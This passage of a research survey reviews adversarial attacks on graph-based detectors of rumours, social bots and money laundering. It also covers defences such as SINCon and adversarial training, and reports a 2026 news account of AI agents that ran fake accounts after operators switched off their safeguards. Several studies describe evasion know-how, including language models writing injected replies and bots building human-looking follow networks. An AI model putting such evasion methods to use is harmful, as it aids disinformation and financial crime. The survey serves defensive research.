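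Zeng and colleagues also built a stronger attack. It first sorts users and posts into communities, which are groups that a random walk tends to stay in. The agents then share the target and other posts from its community, both real and fake. They can learn from the detector's verdicts on related fake posts while its verdict on the target still hasn't changed. This attack fooled GCN on 31 per cent of fake Politifact posts, and GAT and GraphSAGE on 41 per cent each.

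### Why widely shared posts are harder to hide

Wang and colleagues also grouped fake posts by the number of users who had shared them, and attacked each group with ten crowd workers. The table gives the share of Politifact posts that the detectors got wrong.

| Users who shared the post | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
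| 100 or more | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Having many neighbours protects a post, as it does an account, but how much it helps depends on the attacker's resources. When Zeng and colleagues gave the 2023 attack its full 170 accounts, GraphSAGE misclassified 38 per cent of the least shared posts and 24 per cent of the most shared ones. Their own attack raised these error rates to 44 and 35 per cent.

The detector is easiest to fool before a false story has hundreds of sharers, which is also when a platform would want to catch it. Waiting makes the verdict more reliable but lets the story spread.

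Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor both a suspicious post and the other activity of the accounts that shared it. They also advise against trusting accounts just because they shared reliable news in the past. In their tests, 25 accounts with mostly reliable histories were enough to raise GAT's error rate by sharing fake posts directly.

### Pushing rumours down a moderation queue

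A moderation team with limited time may look only at the posts that a detector ranks as most suspicious. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection*, designed an attack on such a ranking, called AdRumor-RL. It works on a graph of users, messages and comments, so it is closer to the social-context detectors than to separate reply trees. The attacker tries to minimise

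$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\log\big(f(v_i)+1\big)}$$

where $f(v_i)$ is the position of rumour $v_i$ in the queue, $w_i$ is its influence, and $Z$ scales the total to lie between 0 and 1. Only rumours near the top of the queue count. Moving a rumour from first place to tenth removes about 71 per cent of its contribution, and moving it from tenth to hundredth removes only another 14 per cent. The attacker therefore gains most by working on influential rumours that are about to be caught.

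Moving one rumour down in the ranking moves others up, perhaps including another of the attacker's own. A new edge can also hurt the attacker by passing suspicion from one rumour to another. AdRumor-RL handles both problems with features that Lyu and colleagues designed by hand, such as how suspicious the messages near a target are and how many edges the attack has already added there. A linear formula weighs these features to choose first a pair of communities, then a user and a message to connect. The weights show, for example, that repeatedly attacking the same place becomes less and less effective.

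The attacker controls a fifth of the authors in the training data and their messages. The attacker can see the detector's scores but does not know how it works. The table gives $J$ before the attack, multiplied by 100, and how much each method lowered it.

| Dataset | Edges added | $J$ before | Fall, best simple rule | Fall, AdRumor-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 80 | 58.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Twitter | 60 | 63.5 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
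| Pheme | 60 | 45.1 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Pheme, fewer rumours | 30 | 31.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The simple rules choose either the most influential rumour or the one that contributes most to $J$. They then connect that rumour to a random ordinary user, or connect its author to a random genuine message. These rules accounted for most of the attack's effect, particularly on the last dataset, where about one message in six was a rumour.

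The test by Lyu and colleagues favours the attacker in two ways. They attacked messages from the detector's own training set, and they trained the program against the detector itself for 1,000 rounds, then averaged the results of the last 100. An operator who made that many trial changes on a live platform would probably lose accounts.

### Replies written by a language model

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting* that reply trees are easier to attack than Wang and colleagues had assumed. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on access to the detector, a well-chosen surrogate model or the ability to alter other users' data. Their own attack only adds replies, which a language model writes.

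Replies usually resemble the post they respond to, and a detector learns to expect this. In the attack that *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes, a language model writes a message on the same general topic as the post but as different from it in meaning as possible. If their measured similarity exceeds 0.35, the model tries again. The attack attaches the new message to the one with the highest influence score in the tree. This score depends on how many connections a message and its neighbours have, because well-connected messages contribute more to the detector's summary of the whole tree. The attack stops when the detector labels the post as not a rumour, or after 50 messages.

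Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to run this attack on three detectors and two datasets, one of about 1,000 Twitter conversation trees and one of about 4,700 Weibo trees. The average tree has 1,111 messages on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, so even 50 fake replies are only about 5 or 6 per cent of an average conversation. Some trees have as few as 10 messages, so 50 fake replies would far outnumber the real ones.

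### Making every reply count about equally

SINCon, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, trains the detector to depend less on any particular part of the tree. If a few messages largely determine the verdict, an attacker can target those messages.

For each training tree, SINCon makes one copy that hides the 10 per cent of messages with the highest influence scores and another that hides the 10 per cent with the lowest. An extra term in the training objective trains the detector to give the original and both copies nearly the same representation, and to give different trees different representations. Without the second requirement, the detector could meet the first by giving every tree the same representation.

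The table shows each detector's accuracy in per cent when the attacker prepared the messages against that detector. BiGCN processes the tree both from the root down and from the replies up. GACL already trains on deliberately altered examples, and GARD learns partly from unlabelled structure.

| Detector and data | No attack | Attack | SINCon, no attack | SINCon, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN, Twitter | 89.8 | 76.0 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
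| BiGCN, Weibo | 91.4 | 64.6 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| GACL, Twitter | 87.5 | 53.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 |
| GACL, Weibo | 92.0 | 49.3 | 90.4 | 85.4 |
| GARD, Twitter | 89.2 | 68.5 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| GARD, Weibo | 93.1 | 71.9 | 91.7 | 82.3 |

GACL did worst under attack, with an accuracy of 49.3 per cent, even though it was trained on altered examples. This figure probably understates the attack's effect, because the attack changes only rumours and about half the trees are not rumours. If the figure covers both kinds, GACL still classified most of the non-rumours correctly and missed nearly all the rumours.

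Across all 18 combinations of detector, surrogate and dataset, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.4. Zhang and colleagues also tried hiding messages at random instead of choosing them by influence. On Weibo, random hiding raised BiGCN's accuracy under attack from 64.6 to 80.2 per cent, compared with 87.0 for the full method. More than two thirds of this gain therefore came from training on incomplete trees, although random hiding lowered accuracy on clean data more than the full method did.

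SINCon also scores influence with the same formula the attack uses to choose its targets. The tests therefore measure protection against an attacker who keeps targeting the messages the defence was trained to discount. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and changes strategy, and they leave other kinds of attack to future work.

### Comments without a graph

Detectors that use only text can also be vulnerable to fake replies. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had three language models write comments that distort the facts, confuse the logic or provoke emotion, and added them to news items. On Weibo posts, the comments lowered the F1 score of a detector called GenFEND from 0.92 to 0.58, where F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Retraining GenFEND with comments of the same kinds raised its F1 to 0.87.

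Tong and colleagues' own detector trains most on whichever kind of comment currently misleads it most. Before this training, attacks lowered its score from 0.96 to 0.79, and afterwards it scored 0.95 on the attacked posts. Emotional comments misled the detector most often, and comments that distorted facts did so least often. But the training and test comments came from the same three models, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that such comments do not fully represent what people write.

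### Old data and present platforms

The conversations in these tests are old. The Weibo trees were published in 2016, the Twitter trees in 2017, and the Politifact and Gossipcop collection in 2020, so almost all of the replies date from before language models could write convincing ones cheaply. Many replies on today's platforms may already be machine-written, which would change both what a detector learns and how far 50 more could shift its output.

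Detecting fake news is easier in these datasets than on a platform. Fact-checkers had already sorted the Politifact and Gossipcop stories into fake and real, whereas most posts on a platform have no verdict and many mix true and false claims. The conversation trees were also nearly complete. The average Twitter conversation covered 66 days and the average Weibo one 103, but a platform has to judge a rumour within hours, from far fewer replies. With so few replies, the detectors would probably be less accurate, and a few dozen injected messages would affect them more.

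None of the simulated graphs allows for real users reacting to what they see. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they kept genuine accounts' behaviour fixed during the attack. Users who mocked or reported a burst of irrelevant replies would add evidence against the post, but a successful campaign might also attract genuine shares that help to hide it.

The mechanisms are likely to generalize better than the reported numbers, since GCN's error rate changed a lot when Zeng and colleagues reran the 2023 attack on the same data.

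It is also uncertain how many platforms run detectors of this kind. Wang and colleagues write of "many deployed GNN-based fake news detectors" but name no platform that uses one. Researchers trained all the detectors in these experiments on public datasets, whereas Facebook, Renren and Alipay have described account detectors that they ran themselves. Research is also moving towards other methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Rethink Rumor Detection in the Era of LLMs* (2025) that language models have fundamentally changed how researchers approach rumour detection. A platform that has a language model assess the claim itself would rely less on who shared it, though planted comments could still mislead the model if the platform included them as evidence.

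## Social bots that choose their connections

Researchers also train GNNs to find social bots, which are software-run accounts that pose as people. The experiments use data from Twitter, where a bot can follow almost anyone without approval, so its operator can choose many of the links that the detector uses.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare bot detectors mainly on four public collections of Twitter accounts, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan explain where the labels came from. For Cresci-15, researchers bought 3,351 fake accounts from three online markets. The human accounts came from volunteers who passed a CAPTCHA and from a hand-labelled political dataset. For TwiBot-20, five active Twitter users judged each account, and at least four generally had to agree on a label. TwiBot-22 has a million accounts and 14 kinds of link, including links between accounts and tweets. Experts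 labelled the 10,199 accounts in MGTAB, which links accounts that follow, mention, reply to or quote one another, or that share hashtags or web addresses.

| Benchmark | Bots | Humans | Links between accounts | Accuracy of giving every account the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 3,351 | 1,950 | 14,220 | 63% |
| TwiBot-20 | 6,589 | 5,237 | 227,979 | 56% |
| TwiBot-22 | 139,943 | 860,057 | 170 million, including links to tweets | 86% |
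| MGTAB | 2,748 | 7,451 | 1,700,108 | 73% |

A detector that labels every account in MGTAB as human is right 73 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 75 per cent there is poor. MGTAB's graph has about 167 links per account, while Cresci-15 has fewer than three and TwiBot-20, which includes more than 200,000 unlabelled accounts, has only about one. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan warn that the labelled accounts in such collections are often far apart in the network, which leaves a graph-based detector little to learn from.

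### One new account beside a bot

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, tried to hide a bot by adding a single account with a single link. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this kind of attack, called node injection, on bot detectors before. Their attacker can see the public network but knows nothing about the detector, and aims to have both the bot and the added account classified as human.

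The attacker first trains a surrogate GNN that has separate weights for the two directions of following. A second network takes the bot's description, the average of its neighbours and the surrogate's weights, and calculates which features a new neighbour should have. A third decides whether to link the new account to the bot itself or to one of the bot's neighbours. The second and third networks train together to minimise

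$$L=\sum_{b}\big(p_b(\text{bot})-p_b(\text{human})\big)$$

where $p_b(\text{bot})$ and $p_b(\text{human})$ are the surrogate's probabilities that account $b$ is a bot or a human once the helper is in place.

The calculated features exist only as numbers inside the surrogate, so a further step converts them into the properties of an account that someone could register, keeping each within a set limit. The helper has no followers and at most 100 active days, while accounts in both of the study's benchmarks average more than 2,000. On TwiBot-22 it may have up to 40,000 posts. Wang and colleagues found text too hard to convert, so they left the helper's biography and tweets blank. The GNNs seldom flagged the helper, but a moderator or a simple rule could easily catch a young account with thousands of posts, no text and no followers.

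### How much the new account contributed

On Cresci-15, about 95 per cent of the protected bots passed as human with each of four GNN detectors. On TwiBot-22, the share ranged from 74 to 94 per cent. These figures include bots that the detectors would have missed anyway, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many bots passed before the attack. Results for two variants of the attack suggest that there were many such bots on TwiBot-22. The table shows the share of protected bots that passed on that dataset. HGT and Simple-HGN, like R-GCN, are GNNs that distinguish between kinds of link.

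| Detector | Crafted account | Crafted account, random link | Copy of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| HGT | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Simple-HGN | 75% | 76% | 74% |
| R-GCN | 74% | 74% | 75% |

In the last column, the new account copied the features of the bot it was supposed to protect. Linking a bot to a copy of itself would not normally make it look more human, yet about three quarters or more of the bots still went undetected. Simple-HGN and R-GCN missed as many bots with the copy as with the crafted account, so they had probably missed most of the bots before the attack. The crafted features seem to have helped against the other two detectors, by 8 points for GCN and 5 for HGT. Choosing the link carefully made little difference against any of the four.

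The crafted features did more to help the new account itself avoid detection. The detectors flagged 3 to 13 per cent of the crafted accounts and 27 to 39 per cent of the copies. This advantage depended on the surrogate. When Wang and colleagues used a surrogate that ignored the direction of following, the detectors flagged 67 to 80 per cent of the new accounts.

The attack was probably more effective on Cresci-15, where detectors usually classify more than 90 per cent of accounts correctly. A detector with 92 per cent accuracy can have missed at most 13 per cent of the bots, whereas 95 per cent evaded detection with a helper. Accounts on Cresci-15 have few links, so one new neighbour can change the average a lot.

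### Steering 200 accounts

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCTRL*, simulated an operator with 200 accounts, made up of 100 simple automated bots, 50 cyborgs with fuller profiles, and 50 accounts with profiles generated by a diffusion model. The operator can see everyone's posts, profiles and links, and knows some of the labels, but can only add links from its own accounts.

The diffusion model starts from the features of a genuine account and mixes in random noise:

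$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar a_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar a_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the list of the genuine account's features, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar a_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. When $\bar a_t$ is 0.9, the mixture contains about 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times the noise. A neural network learns to remove the noise. Given a partly noisy version of a real person's features, it produces a similar but slightly different account. Yang and colleagues use this to imitate operators who copy real profiles with small edits. The result is a list of numbers, and RoBCTRL has no step for turning it into a usable profile.

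Three learning agents, one for each kind of account, then choose which of their accounts should link to each target. The design, including the reward, follows the 2023 multi-agent attack on fake news detectors. The surrogate model is a GCN. Yang and colleagues then took six detectors trained on the original graph and ran them on the altered one. AirGNN, APPNP and SGC are GNNs that combine information from neighbours in different ways. The table shows the six detectors' accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

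| Detector | TwiBot-20 | Cresci-15 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1 → 71.9 | 91.8 → 63.2 | 78.5 → 76.1 |
| GAT | 85.5 → 54.1 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 73.0 → 72.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4 → 84.0 | 95.1 → 56.6 | 85.7 → 83.4 |
| AirGNN | 72.7 → 55.3 | 94.4 → 45.2 | 72.4 → 72.2 |
| APPNP | 76.2 → 65.1 | 94.6 → 49.3 | 83.7 → 77.1 |
| SGC | 78.4 → 69.1 | 92.0 → 53.3 | 75.8 → 74.1 |

### Why the effect was so uneven

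Yang and colleagues attribute the small effect on MGTAB to its density. The attack added about 5,950 links to MGTAB, equal to 0.35 per cent of its links, and about 2,130 to Cresci-15, equal to 15 per cent. This fits the rule that an added link matters less to an account that already has many. The results on MGTAB-Large, which contains the same labelled accounts, support this explanation. The version used in the experiment had far fewer links per account, and five of the six detectors lost between 10 and 12 points on it.

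MGTAB is also a poor test of the attack on two of the detectors, GAT and AirGNN. Before the attack, they scored about what they would have scored by calling every account human. Their accuracy could fall almost no lower, so the result is no evidence that they resisted the attack.

GraphSAGE lost only 1.4 points on TwiBot-20, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the way it samples neighbours. It combines a random selection of each account's neighbours, so it may leave out some of the added ones. This cannot be the full explanation, because GraphSAGE lost 38.5 points on Cresci-15 with the same sampling, and random sampling is as likely to leave out a genuine neighbour as an added one. Profiles on TwiBot-20 may also be informative enough for GraphSAGE to classify accounts largely by their own features.

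A second set of results in the same paper weakens the contrast between the datasets. The six detectors lost an average of 15 points on Cresci-15 and 13 on MGTAB, compared with 41 and 2 in the main results above. GAT fell from 84 per cent to 74 on MGTAB, whereas in the main results it had started at 73. The second set is probably more reliable, because it gives a margin of variation for each figure, while the main results came from a single random seed. It still shows substantial damage, but suggests that much of the difference between the datasets came from how well the detectors were trained.

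Accuracy also doesn't show whether the bots escaped detection, which is what a bot operator would most want to know. The attack's objective rewards any wrong verdict on a target account. After the attack, GCN's accuracy on Cresci-15 was 63.2 per cent, exactly the score for calling every account a bot. Other combinations of errors could give the same figure, but if GCN did flag everyone, every error was a false alarm and the attack hid no bots. On MGTAB-Large, the five damaged detectors scored close to what they would get by calling every account human, which would suit a bot operator much better.

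The simplest accounts caused much of the drop in accuracy. With only the 100 automated bots, GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell to 59.5 per cent. Adding the 50 cyborgs lowered it to 54.4, and adding the 50 generated profiles lowered it only to 54.1. On Cresci-15, adding the generated profiles lowered GCN's accuracy by another 10 points but slightly raised that of GraphSAGE and AirGNN.

It is harder to tell how much the agents' choices mattered. Yang and colleagues' random baseline placed links anywhere in the graph and hardly changed GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20. But RoBCTRL's links all go to the targets, so it would probably do better than this baseline even if its agents chose badly. A fairer baseline would link the same 200 accounts to the targets at random.

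### Bots that build a human-looking network

Bots that use language models can write convincing posts, but they tend to form unrealistic networks. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three earlier simulations, fewer than 2 per cent of pairs of accounts could reach each other through follows. On Facebook, 99.91 per cent of users belong to one connected network. Bu and colleagues therefore set out to give bots some knowledge of how human networks are built.

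Their method, GraphMind, trains a small language model on the human accounts in TwiBot-22. Some training examples are chains of up to six follows, written as text with a reason for each follow. These teach the model to connect distant users through similar and popular accounts. Other examples teach it to judge how close two users are on a four-level scale, and to vary its likes, reposts and comments accordingly. Without the second kind of example, the bots repeated the same few actions with everyone.

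Bu and colleagues then simulated 1,000 bots in 50 communities. The bots first connected within their communities, and the model then proposed chains of follows between accounts that had no path between them. On average, two bots were 4.77 steps apart, compared with 4.7 steps in human networks.

The researchers trained existing detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on the 1,000 bots mixed with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20. The table shows the accuracy of three GNNs that distinguish between types of link, when tested on bots with different amounts of training.

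| Detector | Neither kind of training | Network training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-HGN | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| BotRGCN | 88% | 80% | 72% |
| RGT | 88% | 81% | 74% |

Each kind of training lowered the detectors' scores by about 7 or 8 points, so the choice of follows and the variety of actions mattered about equally. GCN scored lower, at 62 per cent, and a detector that used only text scored 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing because half the accounts in the dataset are bots.

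GraphMind's bots are less of a breakthrough than they appear from these results. RGT also scored 74 per cent on the ordinary bots in TwiBot-22, and GAT scored about 76 or 77 per cent on both datasets, though the two contain different proportions of bots. None of the detectors had seen bots like GraphMind's in training, and a platform that retrained on a few hundred of them would probably do better. Some of the published figures also look like copying errors, because the accuracy and F1 scores of three profile-based detectors on GraphMind's bots are identical to their scores on EvoBot, an earlier simulation.

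Bu and colleagues also compared the model's chains with randomly chosen ones. The model's network had a more human-like distribution of followers, with a few very popular accounts. But the comparison covered only the shape of the network, so it doesn't show whether random links would have fooled the detectors equally well.

GraphMind's larger weakness is that a botnet can control its internal links and still be isolated from the rest of the network, as Bu and colleagues acknowledge. Friendship-based defences such as SybilRank would do well against such a group, however human its internal structure looks. To blend in as the fakes on Renren did, GraphMind's bots would need to persuade real people to follow them back, which the simulation does not test. GraphMind also scales poorly, because the language model can no longer process the whole network when there are more than about 2,000 agents.

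### Detecting bots without the network

If operators can imitate the structure of a human network, a platform can look for evidence outside the graph. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects bots driven by language models using profiles, behaviour and posts, but no graph. To measure how regular an account's behaviour is, it writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string. A repetitive history such as OROROROR shrinks more than a varied one. The detector also scores every post with two tools for recognising machine-written text and summarises each account's scores by their average, spread and extremes. It processes the profile text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

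TRACE-Bot was 98.5 per cent accurate on Fox8-23, which contains 1,140 real bots that posted machine-written text and 1,140 human accounts. It was 97.5 per cent accurate on BotSim-24, which contains simulated bots. Some GNN detectors did much worse on the simulated bots, and three versions of BotRGCN scored between 57 and 69 per cent. But the best graph-based rival, CACL, reached 98.0 per cent on Fox8-23 and 97.0 per cent on BotSim-24. The Fox8-23 test set had about 456 accounts, so TRACE-Bot classified about two more of them correctly than CACL did.

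The detector's success also depended little on behaviour or the text of posts. When Wang and colleagues gave it only profile data, its accuracy was unchanged on Fox8-23 and rose to 99.0 per cent on BotSim-24. With only the posts, it scored 82 per cent on Fox8-23 and 80 per cent on BotSim-24. With only the behaviour sequences, it scored 88 and 55 per cent.

Profiles may separate bots from humans in this data for reasons that would not hold on a platform. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from older collections, several of them dated 2017 to 2019, and one of the profile features is the account's creation date. A detector could therefore learn to recognise old accounts instead of human ones. Profiles are also the easiest thing for an operator to rewrite. Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot with less training data and different proportions of bots, but not against operators who change their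 bots in response to it.

### AI agents that ran fake accounts in 2026

By September 2026, operators were using AI agents to run fake accounts on real platforms. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times article, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened the accounts themselves, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the report, the agents created thousands of accounts, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of fake accounts that Facebook removes in a quarter.

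The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. The report's sources, US officials and security researchers, described the campaigns as crude. Published reports do not make clear whether the campaigns' connections, their wording or something else exposed them, and no platform or security company appears to have released a technical investigation.

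Agents can easily vary their wording, and with training like GraphMind's they could also vary whom they follow. Operators would still have to pay for separate devices and addresses to avoid the other signs that exposed earlier campaigns.

The company that runs a language model may have evidence that a social platform lacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that posed as journalists and a think tank. The Iranian one also posted comments in bulk. When operators use a model on a company's own servers, the company can see what they ask it to write, whatever their accounts' connections look like. It can't see these requests when operators download an open model and run it themselves, as in the September campaigns.

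Better disguise does not guarantee influence. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

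## Money laundering and multiple wallets in payment networks

A bot can follow another account only once, but a bank customer can pay the same person hundreds of times, and each payment has its own amount and time. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, by Dennis Heijmans and three colleagues at Delft University of Technology, reports that more than half of the linked pairs of accounts in the simulated bank data that researchers use had repeated transfers. These pairs accounted for over 91 per cent of all transfers. A detector that merged repeated transfers into one edge would lose much of the detail in the data.

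Launderers use chains of transfers to hide where criminal money came from. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Criminals bring the money into the financial system, move it around to obscure its origin, and spend it on purchases that look legitimate. Banks concentrate on the first two stages, because by the third the laundering has succeeded. A single transfer often looks normal, so investigators need to see several together.

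### The patterns that detectors learn

In a fan-out, one account pays many others, and in a fan-in, many accounts pay one. In a scatter-gather pattern, one account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account. In a cycle, the money returns to the account it left. None of these patterns is proof of a crime, since an employer paying wages creates a fan-out and two friends who lend each other money create a cycle.

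An ordinary GNN misses some of these patterns because averaging over neighbours discards much of the information about who paid whom. Multi-GIN, the main network that Heijmans and colleagues attacked, has several additions to address this. It numbers the transfers at each account, so ten payments from one customer do not look like single payments from ten customers. It passes information along each transfer in both directions, so an account's description covers the accounts it pays as well as those that pay it. It also marks the account at the centre of each calculation, and if the mark comes back after three steps, the account is on a cycle of three.

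Illicit transfers are so rare that the AUC, the usual score for the detectors in earlier cases, can be misleading. Suppose a million transfers include 1,500 illicit ones, and a detector ranks 10,000 legitimate transfers above all of them and the rest below. Its AUC is 0.99, but an investigator working down the list would check 10,000 legitimate transfers before reaching an illicit one. Researchers therefore prefer the PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of illicit transfers, here 0.0015.

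Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, measured how much the graph helps on a dataset from AMLworld, IBM's simulation of banks and their customers. The dataset has 5.1 million transfers over 18 days, about one in 1,000 of them illicit. A GNN adapted with additions like Multi-GIN's had a PR-AUC of 0.65. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and passes no information along edges, scored 0.38 with the same features. A plain GNN of similar size scored only 0.34, so using the graph did not help by itself. They also trained the adapted GNN with a different loss function, which may account for some of its lead.

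### Keeping repeated transfers apart

Most published attacks on GNNs use a table with one row and one column per account, in which each cell records whether one account is linked to another. An attacker using this table cannot redirect one of ten payments between two accounts and leave the other nine unchanged. Heijmans and colleagues instead used a table with a row for each account and a column for each transfer, where −1 marks the sender and +1 the recipient. If A pays B twice, B pays C, and C pays A, the table has three rows and four columns, with a separate column for each of A's payments to B.

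| Account | Transfer 1 | Transfer 2 | Transfer 3 | Transfer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

To redirect the second transfer from B to C, the attacker moves one +1 down a row. Nothing else in the table changes, and the transfer keeps its sender, amount and time. The attacker's objective is

$$\max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde G),\,y\big)$$

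where $f$ is the detector, $y$ holds the true labels, and $\mathcal{L}$ counts the detector's errors. $\mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)$ is the set of graphs that the attacker can reach from the original graph $G$ by redirecting at most $\Delta$ transfers. This is a white-box evasion attack, and the attacker also knows the whole graph and every label. Heijmans and colleagues present the results as a worst case.

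A choice between recipients cannot change gradually, so the method replaces it with probabilities. If the second transfer has a 40 per cent chance of going to C instead of B, B's +1 becomes 0.6 and C's 0 becomes 0.4. The method adjusts these probabilities to make the detector do worse, while keeping the expected number of redirections within the budget. It then draws 25 or 50 definite versions of the graph and keeps the one on which the detector scores worst. Large graphs have too many combinations of transfer and recipient to consider at once (about 2.6 trillion in one AMLworld graph), so the method considers a small block of them at a time and regularly replaces the least useful ones.

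### A penalty for changing the number of cycles

A bank could notice an attack without understanding it, simply because some statistic of the payment network had suddenly changed. Heijmans and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a penalty for changing the number of short cycles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{2n}\Big[(c_2 - c_2')^2 + (c_3 - c_3')^2\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of accounts, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the numbers of cycles of two and three accounts before the attack, and $c_2'$ and $c_3'$ are the numbers after it. Repeated transfers along the same path count as one cycle. The small example starts with one cycle of three accounts and none of two. If the attacker redirects the second transfer to C, A and C pay each other, which adds a cycle of two. The first transfer keeps the cycle of three intact. The penalty is 1/6, or about 0.17.

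The attacker's full objective includes this penalty, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.05, the cycle counts stayed much closer to the original than with no penalty, and the detector's average score under attack rose by less than one percentage point. Larger weights weakened the attack and barely brought the counts any closer to the original. An attacker can therefore keep these counts nearly constant with almost no loss of effectiveness, so a bank would gain little by monitoring them. However, the penalty covers only the total counts of cycles of the two shortest lengths, and Heijmans and colleagues note that a monitor using other statistics could still notice the attack.

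### The attack on artificial graphs

The first test used artificial graphs with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The detector had to decide whether each account fitted each of 11 patterns, such as a fan-in, a scatter-gather or a cycle of up to six accounts. The attacker could redirect any transfers, up to 10 per cent of the total.

The attack lowered the detector's average PR-AUC from 0.99 to 0.80. Redirecting the same number of transfers at random lowered the scores less for almost every pattern. Scores for cycles of five and six accounts fell from nearly perfect to below 0.60, while scores for scatter-gather changed much less. The attack never alters the sender, so the number of payments each account sends stays the same.

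Heijmans and colleagues then tried adversarial training. The resulting detectors kept a PR-AUC of about 0.88 under the same attack and about 0.99 on clean graphs. Training against changes to 0.5 per cent of transfers worked nearly as well as training against changes to 10 per cent.

Some of the remaining loss may come from outdated labels rather than detector errors. The objective compares the detector's predictions with the labels of the original graph. If the attacker redirects one transfer in a six-account cycle, that cycle may no longer exist, and a detector that stops reporting it is right about the altered graph but is still marked wrong. Unless the researchers recomputed the labels after each attack, no detector could have returned to 0.99. This could explain why adversarial training stopped helping at about 0.88 whatever the training budget.

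### Redirecting only the launderers' own transfers

The AMLworld test avoids this problem, because an illicit transfer stays illicit when it goes to a different launderer. It is also closer to what criminals can do, because the attacker could redirect only illicit transfers, and only to accounts that take part in laundering. In the test period of Small HI, the smaller dataset with more crime, this left 1,611 transfers and 6,357 possible recipients. In Small LI, where crime is about half as common, it left 802 transfers and 5,304 recipients.

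When the attacker redirected half of the illicit transfers, Multi-GIN's PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth. When the attacker redirected 5 per cent, or about 80 transfers on Small HI, it fell by less than a twentieth. Redirecting the same transfers to random criminal accounts lowered PR-AUC much less. The attack therefore depended on choosing the right transfers and recipients, which depended on the attacker's full knowledge of the detector.

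A second detector, Multi-PNA, lost about 3 per cent of its score on Small HI but about 24 per cent on Small LI. Random redirection lowered its score by 2 and 4 per cent respectively. The effect therefore varied greatly with the detector and the data, though chance may explain some of the difference because Heijmans and colleagues trained only one copy of each detector on each dataset.

Two of the assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that one person directs all the laundering in the dataset, whereas real gangs would each control only their own accounts. The second is that an account can lose an incoming transfer and still make the payments that the transfer was supposed to fund. However, the attacker cannot change amounts or times, and Heijmans and colleagues leave attacks that combine such changes with redirection to future work.

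Adversarial training worked well in this setting. The detector was trained against an attacker who redirected 20 per cent of illicit transfers. An attacker who redirected half of them then did only about as much damage as random redirection did to a detector without adversarial training. The training changed the detector's score on clean data by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The detectors did worse when the attacker could redirect anyone's transfers to any account, which no launderer could do. With a budget of 10 per cent of all transfers, this attacker lowered PR-AUC by 39 to 70 per cent across four AMLworld datasets, but random redirection alone lowered it by 19 to 64 per cent. On Small HI, that budget is roughly 86,000 transfers, over 50 times the number of illicit ones in the test. Adversarial training against this attacker lowered the detectors' scores on clean data by 2.0 to 6.5 points,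 and on two of the datasets it also made them worse against small attacks. Training against the restricted attacker hardly reduced accuracy.

### Laundering edited to avoid a monitor

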